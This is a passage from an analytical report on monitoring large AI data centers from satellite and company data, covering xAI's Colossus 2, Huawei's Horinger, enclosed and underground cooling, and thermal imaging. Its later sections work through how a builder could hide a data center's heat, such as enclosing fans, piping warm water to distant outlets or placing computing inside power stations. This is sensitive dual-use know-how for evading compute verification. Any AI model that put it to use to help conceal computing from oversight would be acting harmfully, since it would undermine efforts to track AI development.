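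Errors in the cooling model could not explain so large a gap. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that each cooling unit at Colossus 2 could have removed at most twice the predicted heat, which would have brought the total to only 700 MW.

The site then grew quickly. The table lists what Epoch AI's analysts saw and how much IT power they thought was in operation.

| Date | Cooling equipment | Estimated IT power |
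|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | Air-cooled chillers | 239 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | First array of large dry coolers almost complete, two more apparently under construction | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | First array operating, second about half built, more chillers | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | Enough for about 850 MW of IT power | 946 MW |

Adding 30 to 40 percent for overheads gives a facility power of about 640 to 690 MW in April and 1.2 to 1.3 GW in June, so the site passed 1 GW between those dates, which fits the forecast of May. A further check is Cleanview's estimate that about 59 turbines, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 GW, were visible at the Southaven plant in mid-May. The data center had no grid power at the time.

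Epoch AI used a company filing as well as images for the figures in the last column. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, described three stages of the site in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. SpaceX put the first stage at about 110,000 chips and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI took the 210 MW to be the power of the servers and added its usual 14 percent for other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW. It calculated the April and June figures from the filing in the same way.

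For June, the analysts estimated about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the turbines. Both are within about 10 percent of the 946 MW derived from the filing, which is a good result, although the analysts already knew what the company had planned. The chip numbers in the filing also support Epoch AI's objection in January. They add up to at least 440,000 for the three stages, so xAI may still have had fewer than 550,000 chips at the site in June.

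In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026, which was about three months too early. Its analysts were better at measuring the equipment already on the site than at predicting when xAI would install more.

### Fans and vapor at Horinger

In China, analysts had less help from company documents. Local authorities announced progress at Huawei's Horinger campus, but analysts had to work out from pictures when most of the buildings had started running.

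The clearest sign was color on the cooling fans. A high-resolution satellite camera usually has rows of detectors that sweep across the ground as the satellite moves, like the bar of a document scanner. Different colors have separate rows, set slightly apart, so the camera records red and blue light from the same spot a fraction of a second apart.

Software then lays the colors on top of each other. Anything that stayed still, including a fan that is off, lines up and looks normal. A spinning fan blade moves between the red and blue images, so it appears in a different place in each and leaves colored fringes, which Cottier and Bye call "ghosts". A fan that turns twice a second, for example, moves 36 degrees in a twentieth of a second.

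The other sign was vapor. A cooling tower blows out warm, moist air, and in cold weather the moisture can condense into a visible cloud. Epoch AI's analysts saw vapor above some towers in an image from March 5, 2026. Vapor is hard to see in warm weather, and they relied on the fans in images from June 2025 and May and August 2026.

Epoch AI combined these signs with ordinary clues about construction. In the March image, Building 4 had new cooling towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so the analysts did not count it as fully operational. In their assessment for May 12, they no longer mentioned the crane. The building looked complete, some of its fans showed colored fringes, and cars were parked outside. It had probably started operating during those ten weeks, but the images don't show exactly when.

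More images would narrow such gaps, but a recent high-resolution image of a site can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Epoch AI lists seven high-resolution images of Horinger.

Moving fans are better evidence that a data center is running than parked cars, which other trackers have used. SynMax's *The Unseen Progress* looked at a Google campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, where two buildings seemed complete but their parking lots were unfinished or empty. It concluded that the buildings were probably not fully powered yet. That may well be right, but the Federation warns that cars show only that staff are likely on site. Fans are more directly connected to the computers because they remove the heat the computers produce, but a turning fan doesn't show how much heat it is removing or what kind of computing produced it.

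### Judging a zone by its cooling

Analysts left Horinger's north zone out of the AI estimate because its buildings have far fewer cooling towers than nearly identical buildings in the west and south zones. The cooling units that Cottier and Bye compared in the north and south zones had not changed for at least six months. That makes it less likely that Huawei just hadn't finished installing equipment in the north zone, though it doesn't rule out a long pause in the work.

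The conclusion also depends on all the important cooling equipment being visible. This is a reasonable assumption at Horinger, where Huawei left rows of cooling units in the open on neighboring buildings. It was also reasonable at Colossus 2, because xAI wanted people to believe it had more capacity than the images showed. But a builder could make an AI data center look like an ordinary one by enclosing the cooling equipment.

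Epoch AI's published figures for Horinger also include a correction that no image could supply. The visible cooling equipment on the four AI buildings could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI expects 216 MW to be in operation once the last building opens, which it estimates will happen in late December 2026. It reduced the figure by about a quarter because only about 76 percent of server racks in the surrounding district are reportedly occupied.

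### Owners who were not hiding

Almost none of the owners in this record were trying to deceive satellites. Some kept their plans quiet for commercial reasons or to avoid local opposition, but they left their chillers, generators and turbines in view. At Ajman and Colossus 2, the companies exaggerated their progress, and analysts corrected the claims by noticing that something was missing. To expose a hidden data center, analysts would have to find something its owner had deliberately covered or disguised.

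The trackers also had sources they would lack in a secretive state. Epoch AI used drone pictures as well as satellite images at Colossus 2, and the SpaceX filing gave it chip numbers to compare with the cooling.

Selection is an even bigger problem. The database contains only sites that somebody found, so the accuracy of its estimates can't show how many sites the trackers missed. Researchers in other fields sometimes estimate what is missing by comparing two independent lists. If the lists overlap only slightly, many items are probably on neither. This method would work poorly here because the trackers' lists share so many sources. A site that never appeared in the news or the permit databases would probably be missing from all of them, so the lists could overlap heavily and still be incomplete.

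A search in China has the same limitation. Cottier and Bye searched the country's major data center hubs broadly, then reviewed several of the largest candidates in detail. They found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one at Bayin Ulanqab and the other at Wuhu. Their search is useful evidence about the data centers that Chinese companies build in the usual places, but much weaker evidence about any site the government may have deliberately put elsewhere.

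### When sellers withhold pictures

Public trackers depend on companies that can stop selling them images, as happened in 2026 during the war in the Persian Gulf. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, writes that American companies had withheld commercial imagery since April at the request of the US government. In early July, Planet Labs, one of these companies, reopened access to about 250,000 images taken since March 9, as Кенер reported in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026).

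The pressure on satellite companies continued. In late November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported that the government had asked them to limit the distribution of pictures of the region because it was concerned that Iran could use them to target American troops. Such a request may be enough without a legal order. The researcher Ollie Ballinger argues in Ballinger and Toombs' *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (2026) that the companies listen because the government is their biggest customer.

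The restrictions were meant to protect military forces and operations, but restricting images of a whole region can also block pictures of the data centers in it. A government could request similar restrictions to protect its own computing site or an ally's.

Free images would replace only part of what trackers lost. According to Kelevitch, The Washington Post used Sentinel-2 images in May to check 109 satellite images of damage at American bases that Iranian state-affiliated media had published. Sentinel-2 images were also good enough to confirm that work had started at Ajman. But they are too coarse to count fans, let alone show whether one is turning. During a blackout, analysts could still follow the construction of a large data center but would lose their best way to estimate its power.

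Buying images from companies in several countries reduces the risk that one government will block access to them. Epoch AI gets images from Airbus, a European company, and Vantor, an American one. But the August 2026 image that Cottier and Bye used to compare Horinger's north and south zones came from Vantor, so the US government could have asked the company to withhold it.

Governments with their own satellites don't have this problem if the satellites are good enough. Kelevitch gives Turkey's Göktürk-1 a resolution of 0.7 meters. In its images, one of the 5.5-meter fans at Omaha would span about eight pixels, enough to see it clearly. The much smaller fans on an air-cooled chiller would probably blur together, since the Federation of American Scientists finds that they are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimeters.

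## Where the heat goes when cooling equipment is enclosed or underground

A roof over the cooling units at Colossus 2 or Horinger would have stopped analysts from counting them, but it would not have changed how much heat left the site. Nearly all the electricity a site draws becomes heat, and a building can store very little of it, so a builder can choose only how and where the heat leaves. Every option requires openings, water or pipes, and an analyst can calculate the size or amount needed.

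### The heat balance of a 100 MW site

A site with 100 MW of facility power has about 71 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4, or 83 MW at 1.2. Its heat can leave as warm air, water vapor or warm water.

For air, the required flow is:

Air flow = heat ÷ (density of air × specific heat of air × temperature rise)

A cubic meter of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, and it takes about 1,005 joules to warm a kilogram of air by 1°C. If the air warms by 15°C on its way through the building:

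100,000,000 watts ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 15) ≈ 5,500 cubic meters per second

Moving that much air at 5 meters per second requires 1,100 square meters of exhaust openings, about the area of four tennis courts, and roughly the same area of intake openings.

Evaporation removes far more heat per kilogram, because turning water into vapor takes about 2.45 million joules per kilogram:

100,000,000 watts ÷ 2,450,000 ≈ 41 kilograms per second ≈ 3,500 cubic meters per day

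Industry figures are close to this. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, cooling-tower systems use roughly 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year, or about 2,700 cubic meters per day for 100 MW. The lower figure makes sense as a yearly average, since few sites run at full power constantly.

The third route is to take in water from a river or the sea, warm it and return it, which engineers call once-through cooling. Warming a cubic meter of water by 1°C takes about 4.19 million joules, so if the water warms by 10°C:

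100,000,000 watts ÷ (4,190,000 × 10) ≈ 2.4 cubic meters per second

| Route for 100 MW of heat | Flow | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Air warmed by 15°C | 5,500 cubic meters per second | About 1,100 square meters of outlet and as much inlet |
| Evaporation | 3,500 cubic meters per day | A water supply, an air outlet and sometimes a cloud of vapor |
| River or sea water warmed by 10°C | 2.4 cubic meters per second | An intake, an outfall and a stretch of warmer water |

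All three flows grow in proportion to power. A 1,000 MW site would need either 11,000 square meters of air outlet or 24 cubic meters of water per second, the flow of a small river.

### Cooling inside the building

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, cools its data centers by drawing in outside air, running it past the servers and pumping it back out. This takes no water about 90 percent of the time. When the outside temperature is above roughly 85°F (29°C), the incoming air first passes through a wet, sponge-like material, where evaporation cools it. Microsoft's *Modern datacenter cooling* (2023) describes this method as simple and cheap, provided the operator has drinkable water and accepts that indoor conditions will vary with the weather.

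The largest example is the campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, where the AI company Anthropic uses Amazon's chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates 1,037 MW of IT power across 18 operational buildings and says the site uses outside air instead of external cooling equipment. The first 16 buildings have about 57 MW of IT power each. If overheads add 20 percent and the air warms by 15°C, each of these buildings would need about 750 square meters of outlet, equivalent to a strip of louvers 4 meters high and 190 meters long. A strip that size would be easy to fit into a building of this kind.

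Amazon's water use supports the description. AWS's *Indiana Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the company's statewide water withdrawals at about 92,000 cubic meters in 2025. New Carlisle had an estimated 398 MW of IT power from late June of that year. Removing 398 MW of heat by evaporation alone would take about 14,000 cubic meters of water per day, so that statewide total would have lasted less than a week. Nearly all the heat must have left as warm air. An analyst looking for unusual water use would therefore have missed one of the largest AI sites in the world.

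Some equipment at New Carlisle is still visible from above. Epoch AI watches the backup generators and what it calls roof chimneys, and assumes a building begins operating about five months after its roof is complete. A completed roof is a much weaker sign of operation than a turning fan. The power estimate also draws on air permits, and the head of AWS said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. If Amazon had tried to hide the site, analysts might have had only the generators, the chimneys and the size of the buildings.

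Facebook used a similar approach more than a decade ago at its data center in Prineville, Oregon. A two-story "penthouse" above the servers draws in outside air through a grille (Facebook, *Cooling at Scale*, 2015). According to Data Center Knowledge (2012), louvers control how much air enters, a mixing room blends it with warm exhaust if it is too cold, and filters and wet material clean and cool it. A wall of fans then pushes the air through openings in the floor to the servers below. The drawback is that the cooling system takes up the top half of the building.

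A builder who already has ordinary chillers could put them behind a screen or under a louvered roof. A screen blocks the view from the side but leaves the fans visible from above. Slanted louvers can hide the fans from directly overhead and still let air through, though a satellite viewing from another angle may see between the slats. If the slats block half the area, the roof needs 2,200 square meters of louvers to let out the heat from 100 MW at the same air speed.

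The extra resistance adds little to the site's electricity use. Fan power is the air flow multiplied by the pressure the fans must overcome, divided by their efficiency. For 5,500 cubic meters per second and fans that are 60 percent efficient, each additional 100 pascals of pressure takes about 0.9 MW, or less than 1 percent of the site's power. Warm exhaust trapped under the cover is a worse problem because it can flow back into the chillers, which then use more power and may not provide enough cooling on the hottest days. A builder can avoid this by keeping the outlet well away from the inlet, but that takes space and makes the openings harder to disguise.

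### Rising density and warmer water

Epoch AI expects buildings without visible fans to become less viable as chips get denser. Amazon has similarly concluded that air alone is no longer a practical or economical way to cool the densest AI racks inside its halls, and has begun cooling them with liquid. Data Center Frontier's *AWS Unveils AI Data Center Designs Supporting 6X Increase in Density* reported in December 2024 that the company was preparing for a sixfold rise in power per rack within two years.

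New Carlisle may already show a sign of this change. Epoch AI describes the campus as having no external cooling, but it logged unfinished cooling units next to the two newest buildings in June 2026. If Amazon adds such units to the 14 buildings planned for 2028, those buildings will be easier for analysts to measure than the first 16.

Rack density mainly affects how heat gets from the chips to the edge of the building. A builder could carry the heat there in liquid and transfer it to air in an enclosed fan room. One hall at Abilene, with 147 MW of facility power, would need about 1,600 square meters of air inlets and the same area of outlets. Together they would equal about 7 percent of the hall's floor area, so enclosing the fans looks feasible. With five times as much power in the same hall, the openings would equal 36 percent of the floor area, and it would be hard to make the building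 look ordinary.

A builder could also put up more buildings that each use less power, as Amazon did to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI's forecast is probably right about companies, which want to pack chips closely and cool them cheaply. It is less reliable for a state that will accept slower connections between chips, or pay for more land, to keep its fans out of sight.

Warm-water cooling also complicates the forecast. NVIDIA's Rubin servers can take in coolant at 45°C and return it at about 55°C. According to Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia*, chief executive Jensen Huang said the new system uses twice the power of its predecessor with water at the same temperature and about the same airflow. Because the coolant is hotter than the outdoor air in most places, it can lose its heat without refrigeration, so operators can replace most chillers with dry coolers,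 which are large radiators cooled by outside air. NVIDIA expects chillers to run for perhaps 1 percent of the year in some climates, but the Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026) maintains in its title that data centers still need them.

Dry coolers are no easier to hide than chillers. At Colossus 2, analysts followed arrays of dry coolers through construction. Warmer coolant reduces the airflow needed, because the air can leave at a higher temperature, but the air can't leave hotter than the coolant. On a 35°C day, air cooling 55°C liquid can warm by at most 20°C, so removing 100 MW of heat takes at least 4,100 cubic meters of air per second. On a 10°C day, the minimum is about 1,800. Real dry coolers need more air than this, and the builder has to size the openings for the hot day.

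Dropping refrigeration would also help a builder a little by reducing the total heat, because chillers themselves use electricity. If a site with 100 MW of IT power cut its peak PUE from 1.4 to 1.15, the heat leaving it would fall from 140 to 115 MW.

More importantly, a builder can pipe the warm liquid away from the computers. A pipe about one meter across can carry 100 MW of heat if the water flows at 3 meters per second and cools by 10°C at the far end. Air outlets carrying the same heat would need more than a thousand times the pipe's cross-sectional area. The computers could then be in a plain building or a tunnel, with the radiators or water outfall some distance away, and an analyst would have to find both sites and work out that they are linked.

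### Sea water and heat customers

The Lefdal Mine Datacenter on the west coast of Norway combines a tunnel with once-through cooling. It occupies a former olivine mine, 700 meters inside a mountain and 60 meters below sea level. According to DCD's *Data mining* (2025), customers use 80 MW of capacity, and 12 heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each transfer the heat to water from the neighboring fjord. The incoming water is 8°C, according to Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month*. If the water warms by 10°C, removing 80 MW of heat takes about 1.9 cubic meters of it per second.

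From outside, the site blends into the rock face. "We're hidden," its chief commercial officer, Mats Andersson, told DCD, and no local resident has complained about it since it opened in 2017. The owners put the transformers for an expansion in separate halls deep inside the mountain. An analyst who counted fans, chillers or transformers in satellite images would get an estimate close to zero for this site, and would need to notice the entrance, the power line or the warmed water instead.

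Dense AI hardware can run inside the mountain. Lefdal already offers liquid cooling for 300-kilowatt racks, which draw about three times the power of the AI racks that ordinary air conditioning can't handle. Using the rule of thumb of 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents, 80 MW could support about 80,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing as Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus. But 80 MW is less than the IT power of one hall at Abilene.

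Further phases of 120 and 200 MW would bring Lefdal to 400 MW, roughly the IT power of four Abilene halls. Underground sites of frontier size therefore seem physically possible, but they would need a suitable cavern, a strong power supply and plenty of cold water.

Putting the computers in the sea removes the need for an intake. Microsoft ran a sealed pod of servers off the coast of Scotland for two years, as Area Development's *Peek a Boo Data Centers* (2025) recounts, and Shanghai now has an undersea data center connected to wind power. The approach is attractive partly because it uses less electricity. In Shanghai Municipal Government's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026), Li Zhen of Tsinghua University says cooling takes about a third of a conventional data center's electricity. Neither project shows that anyone could install hundreds of megawatts of computing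 on the seabed, let alone do so secretly.

Another option is to sell the heat. A data center cut into the bedrock under Helsinki warms thousands of homes, and the Norwegian government's *A data centre industry for a greener future* notes that 9 of the country's 18 largest data centers recover heat, mostly for local systems. This spreads the heat over a town instead of releasing it at one spot. If a home needs 12,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year, a 100 MW site produces as much heat in a year as about 73,000 homes need.

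Those homes need most of their heat in winter, but the chips produce it all year, so the site needs a second outlet that can take almost all of the heat in July. Even a customer with steadier demand may not want much of it. A proposed salmon hatchery beside Lefdal, for example, would use only 20 to 25 percent of the site's heat. Selling heat also requires pipes and contracts, and people at the heating company would know where the warm water comes from. A state might be able to keep them quiet, but it would have to monitor more people.

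### Mines, bunkers and tunnels

The natural coolness of the rock, which operators of underground data centers often advertise, does little to cool 100 MW of computing. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) reports that Iron Mountain's former limestone mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania, stays between 53 and 55°F (12 to 13°C). That temperature suits the documents and film stored there, but a 100 MW data center would produce 8.6 trillion joules of heat per day. Warming a cubic meter of typical rock by 10°C takes about 22 million joules, so one day's heat would warm almost 400,000 cubic meters by that amount. After a year, the warmed volume would equal a cube more than 500 meters on a side.

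Even that assumes the heat could spread through the rock in time, but it moves only about 30 centimeters on the first day and more slowly after that. The tunnel walls would get hot while the rock farther in stayed cool. An underground site therefore needs the same flow of air or water as a surface building, and it has to pass through shafts, tunnels or pipes.

Moving air faster would allow smaller openings. At 10 meters per second, removing 100 MW of heat would still take about 550 square meters of outlet, or 28 shafts that are each 5 meters across, plus another 28 for incoming air. This is probably why large underground data centers tend to use water, as Lefdal does. Smaller sites can use air, but they contribute less to a secret AI program.

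Existing caverns save the builder most of the digging. Bahnhof, a Swedish internet provider, operates its Pionen data center in a civil defense bunker from 1943, about 30 meters below Stockholm, and is converting another wartime bunker in Gothenburg. Miller writes that building underground is expensive and that most projects reuse caves, mines or military shelters. Andersson told Capacity Media that using the old mine cut Lefdal's construction costs to 40 or 50 percent of those of a data center above ground. But the builder needs an existing cavern that is large enough and in the right place, and rivals may know where the country's big mines are.

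Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, dug tunnels for part of its data center in Guizhou. Footage described in South China Morning Post's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou* shows the five entrances, each about 15 meters high and containing two floors. The planted hillside looks like natural caves from a distance, according to Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). The disguise is only partial, because about 440,000 of the complex's 470,000 square meters are outside the tunnels.

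The tunnels hold about 50,000 of the 300,000 servers the site can accommodate. At 300 to 500 watts each, which is typical of ordinary servers, they would use 15 to 25 MW. Applying the American average power density to the 30,000 square meters inside the tunnels gives 49 MW of facility power. Both estimates are a small fraction of the power a frontier site uses.

The excavation was large for that capacity. If the two floors fill tunnels 15 meters high throughout, Tencent removed about 225,000 cubic meters of rock. That rock has to be put somewhere, and radar may detect the digging or the ground settling above it. A finished tunnel can be almost invisible in an ordinary photograph even if an earlier one clearly shows its construction.

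### Inside a steelworks or power station

A builder who doesn't want to cover the cooling equipment could put the data center where analysts already expect to see heat. Power stations, steelworks and chemical plants have cooling towers, water intakes, large substations and people on site at all hours. Analysts would see the equipment but attribute it to another industrial process. Epoch AI's confusion over the cooling units at Fairwater shows how easily analysts can make such a mistake even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

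The size of the host plant limits how much computing it can disguise. A nuclear or coal power station that produces 1,000 MW of electricity discards roughly 1,500 to 2,000 MW as heat. Adding a 100 MW data center would increase that heat by 5 to 7 percent, which an outside observer could easily attribute to the weather or to how the plant was running. A 1,000 MW data center would increase it by 50 to 67 percent and might require a second set of cooling towers.

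Warm-water cooling makes this arrangement easier. On a warm day, a cooling tower may only cool water to around 30°C, which is too warm for older servers without a chiller but cool enough for hardware that accepts coolant at 45°C. A data center at a power station can also take its electricity before it reaches the public grid. An analyst who knew how much fuel the station burned and how much electricity it exported could look for the missing 100 MW, but the state would control both sets of records.

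Steelworks are a less natural match because their power demand is less steady than a data center's. A large electric arc furnace can draw 100 MW or more, but in bursts as it melts each batch of scrap. A working steelworks also has deliveries, stockpiles and finished metal leaving by road or rail. If these stopped while the cooling continued, the heat would look suspicious. A builder would do better to add computing to a working plant than to convert a closed one and imitate its activity.

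This conclusion comes from energy balances, not from a test against real analysts. It suggests that data centers are easier to hide at industrial sites than in a lone building in open country, at least at tens or low hundreds of megawatts. A search limited to buildings that look like data centers would probably miss those hidden at industrial sites.

### Ordinary reasons for enclosed designs

Saving electricity is enough to explain Amazon's design for New Carlisle, without any motive to hide the site. The company avoids chillers because they typically require 25 to 35 percent more electricity, often when the grid is already under strain. In Madison County, Mississippi, it expects to cool with outside air for about 91 percent of the year, according to an Amazon brochure (2026). Amazon has two large AI sites there, and the second has 228 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland*.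 Together with New Carlisle, they have about 1,550 MW, or a tenth of the IT power in Epoch AI's database. Enclosed cooling is therefore already common among large, openly acknowledged AI sites.

Data center builders may also enclose cooling equipment to reduce noise. Facebook promoted its enclosed system partly because it was quieter than other large cooling systems, and a builder near homes may have to muffle its fans to meet local rules. Having fewer machines outdoors may also reduce complaints about a building's appearance.

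War has added a stronger motive for enclosing equipment. In March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). By October, *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) had also described attacks on data centers in Russia and Ukraine. Lefdal's owners had already cited drones as one reason for moving transformers inside the mountain, according to Datacenter Forum.

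Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the Emirates is reconsidering its 5 GW AI campus near Abu Dhabi (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, republished by The Jerusalem Post). The country will probably spread the data centers over several sites and is considering putting some underground. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, adds that the options include blast-resistant concrete and mountain sites for the most sensitive military work. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

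A design like this would make the computing harder to measure, even if its main purpose were protection. The Emirates can also tell its allies exactly where an underground hall is without reducing its physical protection. Secrecy may have limited value against Iran, whose armed forces released a video with a map of the campus in April, before its location was public.

Enclosed cooling is weak evidence of concealment. Suppose that every secret data center has enclosed cooling, but so do a third of ordinary ones. Learning that a site's cooling is enclosed would then triple the odds that the site is secret. If the odds started at 1 to 1,000, they would rise to only 3 to 1,000.

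## Detecting heat and exhaust gases from orbit

A roof over the cooling equipment hides the fans, but their exhaust still warms the surfaces it blows across, and a thermal camera can record that warmth from orbit. If the site burns gas for its own electricity, other instruments can measure the pollution from its turbines. Both methods can show that something is running under a cover, but they are much worse at showing how much power it uses.

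### From radiation to temperature

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more:

Radiated power per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

The temperature is in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). Emissivity measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the surface radiates. A perfect radiator gives off about 419 watts per square meter at 20°C and 479 at 30°C.

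A satellite camera records this radiation only in a band of wavelengths that the air lets through. Software then corrects for the air's own radiation, assumes an emissivity, and calculates the temperature that would produce the recorded signal. At wavelengths around 11 micrometers, a 5 percent error in emissivity shifts the calculated temperature by about 3°C. Paint and concrete usually have an emissivity of around 0.9 or higher, while bare metal can be below 0.3. Bare metal also reflects the cold sky, so it can look tens of degrees colder than it is.

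Temperature differences within a thermal image are more reliable than the temperature at any one spot. *HeatMat* (2026) compares its computer simulation of city temperatures with a Landsat image of Detroit from July 2024. The warm and cool areas were in similar places, but the absolute temperatures differed, possibly because the Landsat record had no correction for the atmosphere or for emissivity.

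Thermal pictures are coarse partly because infrared waves are long. The smallest detail that a mirror of a given size can resolve is proportional to the wavelength, and thermal infrared at 11 micrometers has about 20 times the wavelength of visible light. With the same mirror, a mid-wave infrared camera at around 4 micrometers can resolve detail nearly three times finer. But only about 1 percent of the radiation from a surface at 20°C falls in that band, and in daylight the camera also picks up reflected sunlight.

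### A warm surface in a large pixel

A pixel records roughly the average of everything inside it. Suppose a row of cooling units is 10°C warmer than its surroundings and fills 5 percent of a 100-meter Landsat pixel:

0.05 × 10°C = 0.5°C

A warm surface of 500 square meters fills 5% of a pixel that covers 10,000 square meters. A 0.5°C rise in the pixel's average temperature is hard to distinguish from the ordinary temperature differences between a pale roof, a parking lot and a field.

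A 3.5-meter pixel covers only 12.25 square meters, so the same cooling units would fill about 40 pixels. Each pixel entirely within the warm area would show the full 10°C rise. An equally warm object the size of a small window, about 0.6 square meters, would fill 5 percent of a pixel and raise its reading by 0.5°C.

The assumed 10°C is realistic. Arizona State University researchers measured air leaving air-cooled condensers at four data centers near Phoenix at 14 to 25°F (8 to 14°C) warmer than the air around the equipment, according to Facilities Dive.

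HotSat-2, which SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, has pixels of this smaller size. The company began selling images from it on June 29, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

| | Landsat | HotSat-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel width | 100 meters | 3.5 meters |
| Wavelengths | Around 11 and 12 micrometers | About 3.7 to 5 micrometers |
| Reading for 500 square meters that is 10°C warmer | 0.5°C in one pixel | Up to 10°C in about 40 pixels |
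| Area of one picture | More than 30,000 square kilometers | 16 square kilometers |
| Access | Free | Sold to order |

HotSat-2's sharper camera covers much less ground than Landsat's. Epoch AI's search for Amazon's buildings in Mississippi covered about 1,900 square kilometers, which would take roughly 120 HotSat-2 pictures. Landsat covers that area in one picture, but each Landsat satellite passes over a place only every 16 days. A thermal search of a whole country for hidden data centers would therefore have to use pictures too coarse to show most of them. HotSat-2 is more useful once other evidence has pointed to a site.

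SatVu (2026) plans eight satellites, with another launch scheduled for this year. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a full constellation could offer up to 20 passes a day. That would help to catch a site switching on, but thick cloud blocks thermal infrared, so some passes would not show the site.

### SatVu's pictures

The best-known thermal image of a data center is still that of the Rockdale bitcoin mine. SatVu says the image shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant, but the release includes no power figure or operator records to check this against.

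SatVu also presented the picture as near-real-time on its release in December 2025, although it was about two years old and the company had no working satellite at the time. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the picture came from HotSat-1, which worked only from June to December 2023, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*.

Rockdale was also an easy target. SatVu did not name the facility, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* points to the 700 MW mine that Riot Platforms runs there. Imaging a site that large, with its cooling equipment in the open, doesn't show whether the camera can detect a smaller, covered one.

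SatVu's marketing to investors goes further than its evidence. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) offers proof that a data center has started up, often days or weeks before any announcement, and monitoring that works regardless of weather. A vice president told Payload that high-resolution thermal images can show "what is happening underneath the structure". They can't show this directly, because a thermal camera records only the outer surface and can detect indoor activity only if it warms that surface.

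The closest thing to a demonstration involves an oil refinery. HotSat-2 recorded activity at the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on April 25, 2026, two days before the government announced its first products refined from domestic crude, according to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026). This is good evidence that the satellite can detect that a plant is operating before its owner announces it. A data center would be a harder case, because parts of a refinery run hundreds of degrees hotter than a chiller.

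The Federation of American Scientists expects HotSat-2 to show useful heat signatures from roofs, chillers and substations, but lists thermal imaging of working data centers as a subject for future research.

### Warm land around data centers

Independent researchers have tried to detect data centers' heat with older, free satellite data. In *The data heat island effect* (2026), Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues used land surface temperatures from MODIS, a NASA instrument, on a grid of 500-meter cells. They began with more than 11,000 data center locations and kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas. For each data center, they removed seasonal effects and compared the temperature around the month it opened with the average over the previous five years.

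Surface temperatures were 2.07°C higher on average after the data centers opened, and the rise at individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1°C. Comparison periods of one to ten years gave nearly the same result. The average rise was still 1°C at 4.5 km away, and Marinoni and colleagues found some warming out to 10 km.

The study assumes that waste heat caused this warming and doesn't compare data centers with other new buildings. If the assumption is right, free satellite data could reveal a hidden data center from kilometers away. The blogger Andy Masley argues that the satellite was mostly measuring roofs and pavement where there had been grass. If built surfaces are 20°C warmer than grass on a sunny day, covering a tenth of a 500-meter cell with them would raise its average temperature by 2°C. A tenth of a cell is 25,000 square meters, about half the floor area of one hall at Abilene. Covering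 45 percent of the cell would account for a rise of 9°C.

Masley also calculated how much a data center's waste heat could warm the surrounding land. Spreading 100 MW evenly over a circle 1.6 km in radius gives 12.5 watts per square meter. Each degree of warming makes the ground lose at least 10 more watts per square meter, so even if all the heat reached the ground, it could not sustain the 1.5°C of warming that the study found at that distance. Masley thinks only 2 to 5 percent would reach the ground, enough to warm it by 0.02 to 0.05°C.

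This argument is strongest for land far from the building. In the data center's own cell, 100 MW is 400 watts per square meter. If 2 percent of that heat warmed surfaces there, the same method would give a rise of about 0.6°C. But probably few of the sites were that large. The study calls them AI hyperscalers, but its list goes back to 2004, and even the American hyperscale sites that Guidi and colleagues studied average only 40 MW.

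The timing of the warming is harder to explain, because temperatures jumped when the sites opened, while construction should have changed the land over many months. Masley first suggested that builders finish roofs and parking lots last, then withdrew the part about roofs and called the jump a mystery. Inaccurate opening dates could partly explain it. Waste heat doesn't explain it well, because operators fill data centers gradually. The Uptime Institute (2026) makes the same objection, though it accepts that people living near a data center may notice heat from its cooling systems.

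Changed land cover is probably the main cause of the warming, so the study is of little use for finding hidden computing. A new warehouse would warm the same cell in much the same way. Comparing data centers with warehouses of similar size and age, preferably at night, would be more useful.

The Arizona measurements are better evidence of waste heat because the researchers measured air temperature upwind and downwind of data centers. ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that downwind neighborhoods were as much as 4°F (2.2°C) warmer, and Facilities Dive reports warming of at least 1.3°F (0.7°C) a third of a mile away. Thermometers on the ground can detect this warming, but a satellite that measures surface temperature mostly can't, because clear air emits very little in the wavelengths thermal cameras use.

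### Warmth as a measure of power

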